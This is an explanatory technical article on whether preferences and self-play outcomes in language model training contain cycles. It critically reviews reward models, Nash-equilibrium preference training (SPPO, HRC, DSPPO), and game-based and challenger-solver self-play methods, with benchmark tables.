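Language models can play games against each other, or a judge can compare two answers to the same prompt and pick a winner. In both settings, the theory of cycles applies, and results can mix skill and cycles as they can between Go programs. The theory doesn't apply directly when one model writes problems and another solves them, which developers also call self-play. Evidence that language models cycle during training is much weaker than the evidence from StarCraft II and Go.

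### Why a reward score can't express a cycle

Developers usually train language models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The reward model normally uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which is Elo's formula with answers in place of players. The log-odds that a judge prefers answer y to answer z are r(y) − r(z), where r is the reward, so the predicted preferences have no cyclic component.

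Suppose answer A is more helpful than B, B is more honest than C, and C follows the instructions better than A. If judges decide each comparison by that difference alone, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When the three preferences are equally strong, the rewards are equal, like the Elo ratings of rock, paper and scissors, even though the judges have clear preferences.

A reward score can also be misleading when there is no cycle. If three answers have the earlier win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, the second gets the highest reward, just as the second player got the highest Elo rating. Reinforcement learning would then favour the second answer over the first, even though judges prefer the first.

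### How cyclic are real judgements?

There is good evidence that preferences can be cyclic. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which each step slightly raised the prize and lowered the chance of winning. Some people consistently chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the series but the better chance when they were far apart, which makes a cycle. Majority votes can also form cycles, as in the earlier example with three judges.

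It is harder to say how common such cycles are among answers to a prompt. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that preferences between answers combine a general order of quality with cycles of style, but their direct test uses cycles they built themselves. Ordinary preference data often can't settle the question, because a cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt and many datasets have only two. A measurement would also need enough judgements of every pair to tell a weak preference from a tie, and would have to show each pair in both orders, since judges may favour the answer they read first.

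Comparisons between whole models give a rough indication of whether cycles exist. In the LMArena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, the equilibrium put all its weight on one model, so no other model beat it by a majority and there was no cycle at the top of the table. There could still be cycles lower down, or among answers to particular prompts.

### Training towards a Nash equilibrium of preferences

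In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed training on the preferences themselves, without first reducing them to a reward. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the model π that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a judge prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The solution is the maximal lottery again, with answers in place of models. It therefore makes the right choice in the example with 60%, 60% and 90%, where it always gives the first answer.

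Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) approximates this equilibrium in rounds. For each prompt, the current model writes several answers, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the current model's answers. Training then aims for

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × win rate),

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, an answer that wins 60% of the time becomes 22% more likely relative to one that wins 40%.

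SPPO trains a model against its latest copy, so the current model can cycle if preferences are cyclic. The convergence guarantee applies to the average of the models from all rounds, much as in fictitious play, but developers normally use the last model. Training lasted only three rounds in the experiments that follow, so the guarantee is little help in predicting the outcome.

### Modelling ratings and cycles separately

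The General Preference Model (GPM), an earlier preference model, assigns each answer a point in each of one or more planes. It compares two answers by adding up the signed areas between their points, so it is a sum of disc games. It needs at least two planes to represent both a cycle and an answer that beats every member of the cycle.

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle that the planes cannot represent together with a dominant answer. Their proof establishes less than they claim, because it fixes the positions of the cycle's points in advance and makes them identical in every plane. The same cycle would fit into one plane, leaving the others free.

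Their own model, Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC), adds a reward to GPM:

s(y, z) = r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z),

where s is the log-odds that a judge prefers y to z, and c is GPM's sum of areas. This is the form of multidimensional Elo, except that a neural network calculates the ratings and points from the text, so it can assess answers it has never seen. The network limits how large a reward can be and keeps every point at distance 1 from the origin. It also reads the prompt to decide how strongly the areas should count.

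For the test with artificial cycles, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates four answers to each prompt on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They chose three answers that formed a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality, and a fourth that beat all three. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75%, as the models learned to pick the fourth answer in the three pairs that included it while still guessing on the other three. It then rose towards 100% for the models that learned the cycle, which one-plane GPM failed to do. HRC finished the first stage sooner than two-plane GPM and reached a higher final accuracy.

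The gains were smaller on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a preference model mostly has to pick the best of four answers. The table shows average accuracy for preference models built from either of two language models, one with about 2 billion parameters and the other with about 8 billion.

| Preference model | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Bradley-Terry** | 55.9% | 70.1% |
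| **GPM, one plane** | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| **GPM, two planes** | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| **HRC, one plane** | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| **HRC, two planes** | 57.1% | 70.7% |

HRC scored best with both language models, but this doesn't show that the judgements contain cycles, because picking a correct answer over incorrect ones requires only a ranking. The researchers put particular weight on the Ties category, where each question has several equally good answers. With Llama, HRC scored 74.51% in this category, compared with 73.53% for both Bradley-Terry and two-plane GPM. All the published scores in the category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be a single question. Removing one design feature at a time from HRC changed its average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, and its lead is about the same size as these changes.

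The two parts of HRC don't separate skill from cycles cleanly either. The part c is purely cyclic only if the points average to the centre of the disc. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), about halfway to the rim, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that c may contain some transitive signal. If the answers to a typical prompt are spread in the same way, at least 28% of the squared size of c comes from rating differences.

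### Does the cyclic part improve training?

The researchers then trained a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters for three rounds, using each preference model in turn. They also tried their own version of SPPO, called DSPPO, which changes the weights of HRC's two parts from round to round. In round t, the preference score is

(1 + λ/√t) × rating part + (1 − λ/√t) × cyclic part.

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's and adjusts for length. Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts and an older version of GPT-4 as the opponent. These are the win rates after the third round:

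| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval, Gemma preferences | AlpacaEval, Llama preferences | Arena-Hard, Gemma preferences | Arena-Hard, Llama preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 33.1% | 33.1% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| **Bradley-Terry, SPPO** | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| **GPM, SPPO** | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| **HRC, SPPO** | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| **HRC, DSPPO** | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

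Training with plain Bradley-Terry preferences already provided most of the improvement, 7 to 14 points. With preferences from the larger model, replacing Bradley-Terry with HRC made almost no difference on AlpacaEval under SPPO. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, and several of the differences are smaller than that.

GPT models judged the answers in both benchmarks, and their judgments may be biased. In a check on 500 pairs of answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human annotator on 88%. Three GPT judges also all ranked HRC with DSPPO first, GPM second and Bradley-Terry last, although the gap between first and last ranged from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

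DSPPO's success is weak evidence that the cyclic part of the training signal helps, because the schedule gives that part little weight. The best results came with the recommended λ = 1, which gives the rating part weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58 in the three rounds and the cyclic part weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42.

In the reverse schedule with λ = −2, the rating part has a negative weight in all three rounds, so training pushes against the ratings. The AlpacaEval win rate still rose from 33.1% to 37.3%. A purely cyclic signal can't make answers better on average, so the supposedly cyclic part probably carries a good deal of information about ordinary quality. This fits the off-centre points. HRC may be a better preference model, but we can't tell from the benchmark gains how much of the improvement comes from representing cycles.

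### Zero-sum games against a copy

Text games are closer to the earlier examples, because the two players have opposite scores and a language model can play both sides. SPIRAL, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model by self-play on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game to improve its general reasoning. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares self-play methods and lists an average of 47.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks for SPIRAL, up from 42.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base without self-play training.

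*GameSmith* extends SPIRAL's three games with 26 new ones written by a language model. Fixed code assigns the rewards and keeps hidden information hidden, and a second model implements each game independently to check that the rules work as described. Changes to the rules, board sizes and notation bring the total to 336 variants. Training begins with distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing these games against itself. Self-play comes second. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks:

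| Model | Before training | After distillation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B-Base** | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| **Qwen3-8B-Base** | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| **Mistral-Nemo-Instruct** | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| **GLM-4-9B** | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Distillation accounts for most of the gain, and self-play adds between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points when it used SPIRAL's games and original training rule after a distillation stage. The self-play scores come from checkpoints selected from each run, so some of the smallest gains may be due to this selection.

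The opponent in these runs is always a copy of the current model, never a past version or a member of a population, so variety comes only from the games. A model that has learned a narrow counter to its own habits in Kuhn poker may play a different game next, but it never plays Kuhn poker against an older version of itself. Training could therefore cycle, especially since Kuhn poker is one of the games in which Bertrand and colleagues found that ratings alone predicted results poorly.

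Tests against an outside opponent show modest improvement. On 54 game variants held out from training, the distilled GameSmith model won 39.7% of best-of-three series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct before self-play and 42.5% after. The model trained on SPIRAL's games rose from 26.7% to 33.5%. With 702 series for each figure, the standard error of a change is about 2.6 points, so the GameSmith model's gain could be chance, while the SPIRAL model's is probably real. Some of the skill involved is very basic, since even after self-play the SPIRAL model lost a quarter of its board games by moving to an occupied square or exceeding the length limit.

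In SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from 7–13% at the start of self-play to 25–31% at the end. The researchers attribute this to models learning to play a small, fixed set of games to a draw. These draws resemble the stalling that Pollack and Blair described in self-taught players, and they reduce the training signal even without a cycle. On the larger set of games, the share of draws stayed between 3% and 15%.

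Unreliable estimates of expected game scores explain another cycle-like pattern better than a cycle of strategies does. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the new games with SPIRAL's training rule, its benchmark scores peaked early, fell below the starting point for most of the run and then recovered. The benchmark scores stayed above the starting point under GameSmith's own rule, which uses the same kind of opponent and differs only in how it makes those estimates.

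### Challengers and solvers

Other methods have one model set problems for another. Language Self-Play, which Jakub Grudzien Kuba and colleagues introduced in 2025, pits a proposer against a solver. R-Zero, another method from 2025, trains a challenger and a solver that both start from the same language model. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one several times. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the challenger's reward is

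min(s, 1 − s),

minus a penalty for writing similar questions in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. The solver is then rewarded for matching its own most common answer, which serves as the correct one.

This game is not symmetric, because the two sides have different options, and not zero-sum, because their interests partly coincide. If the most common answer appears in three of ten attempts, the challenger's reward before penalties and the solver's average reward are both 0.3. If it appears in five, both are 0.5. Their interests conflict only when it appears in more than half of the attempts. At eight out of ten, for example, the challenger gets 0.2 and the solver 0.8.

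A table of challengers and solvers can't be split directly into rating differences and cycles, because the game isn't symmetric. If the rewards are exact opposites, the developer must first make the game symmetric, for example by having each model set problems for the other. Otherwise, only the decompositions for general games apply.

Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's early gains didn't last. With Qwen3-4B-Base, its average on the mathematics benchmarks reached 49.1% in the third round but fell to 42.9% by the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6%. The 8-billion-parameter version fell only from 54.7% to 53.1%. Meanwhile, the challenger's questions became more repetitive. GPT-4o compared new questions with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it classified as equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%.

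R-Zero's penalty missed this because it compared only the wording of questions within one batch. A question about chickens and rabbits can require the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. R-Diverse translates each question into a short program that solves it, compares the programs, and penalises similarity to questions from all earlier rounds. It also fills 30% of the solver's training set with old questions to prevent forgetting, much as a league keeps past players.

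With these changes, the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, and the smaller model's average mathematics score rose to 52.6% by the fifth round. Removing the memory of earlier rounds reduced that score to 49.6%, and removing only the old questions from the solver's training reduced it to 51.2%. Repetition therefore seems to be one cause of the decline. Another may be the solver's mistakes, because training rewards its most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

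### Cycling or loss of variety?

Li and colleagues call the repetition across rounds "mode cycling", but they mean that the challenger returns to old kinds of questions, not that newer versions lose to older ones. The evidence from these experiments differs in this respect:

| Finding | Cycling between strategies? |
|---|---|
| Preferences built from UltraFeedback form loops | The loops are real, but the researchers built them in |
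| Draws increase in SPIRAL's games | No, this is stalling |
| Benchmark scores fall and recover under SPIRAL's training rule | No direct evidence, and a better estimate of expected scores prevents the fall |
| R-Zero repeats earlier problems and its scores fall | No, this shows loss of variety |

None of these findings measures the cyclic component of a self-play run, but the published figures allow two rough calculations. The first uses GameSmith's held-out games. Qwen3-4B-Instruct won 57.5% of series against the GameSmith model and 66.5% against the SPIRAL model, and the GameSmith model won 62.7% against the SPIRAL model, so the three have a consistent order. Subtracting one half from each win rate gives a curl of 0.075 + 0.127 − 0.165 = 0.037, with a standard error of about 0.03, and a cyclic share of about 1%. But the models come from separate training runs, and averaging over 54 game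 variants could hide cycles in individual games.

The second calculation uses a table from Li and colleagues, who tested the untrained model and the solvers from all five rounds of R-Diverse on 200 questions from each round. From the untrained model to the last solver, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 60.5% on the first round's questions and from 39% to 50.5% on the fifth round's. One skill rating per solver and one difficulty rating per set of questions account for 94% of the variation in the 30 results. The remainder is typically 1.5 percentage points, or three questions in 200, which could easily be chance. This remainder isn't a cyclic component, because solvers and questions have different roles. Still, a solver that was cycling would get worse at old questions before it got better again, and the table shows little sign of that. The table covers only R-Diverse, so it can't show what happened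 to R-Zero's solver as its scores fell.

To measure cycles directly, a developer would have to save versions throughout a self-play run and have every pair play each other, swapping seats in the same game. Twenty versions form 190 pairs, so 400 games per pair would mean 76,000 games. If all the versions were equally strong, luck alone would make the table of results look about 90% cyclic, so the developer would also need to run the earlier check on two separate halves of the games.
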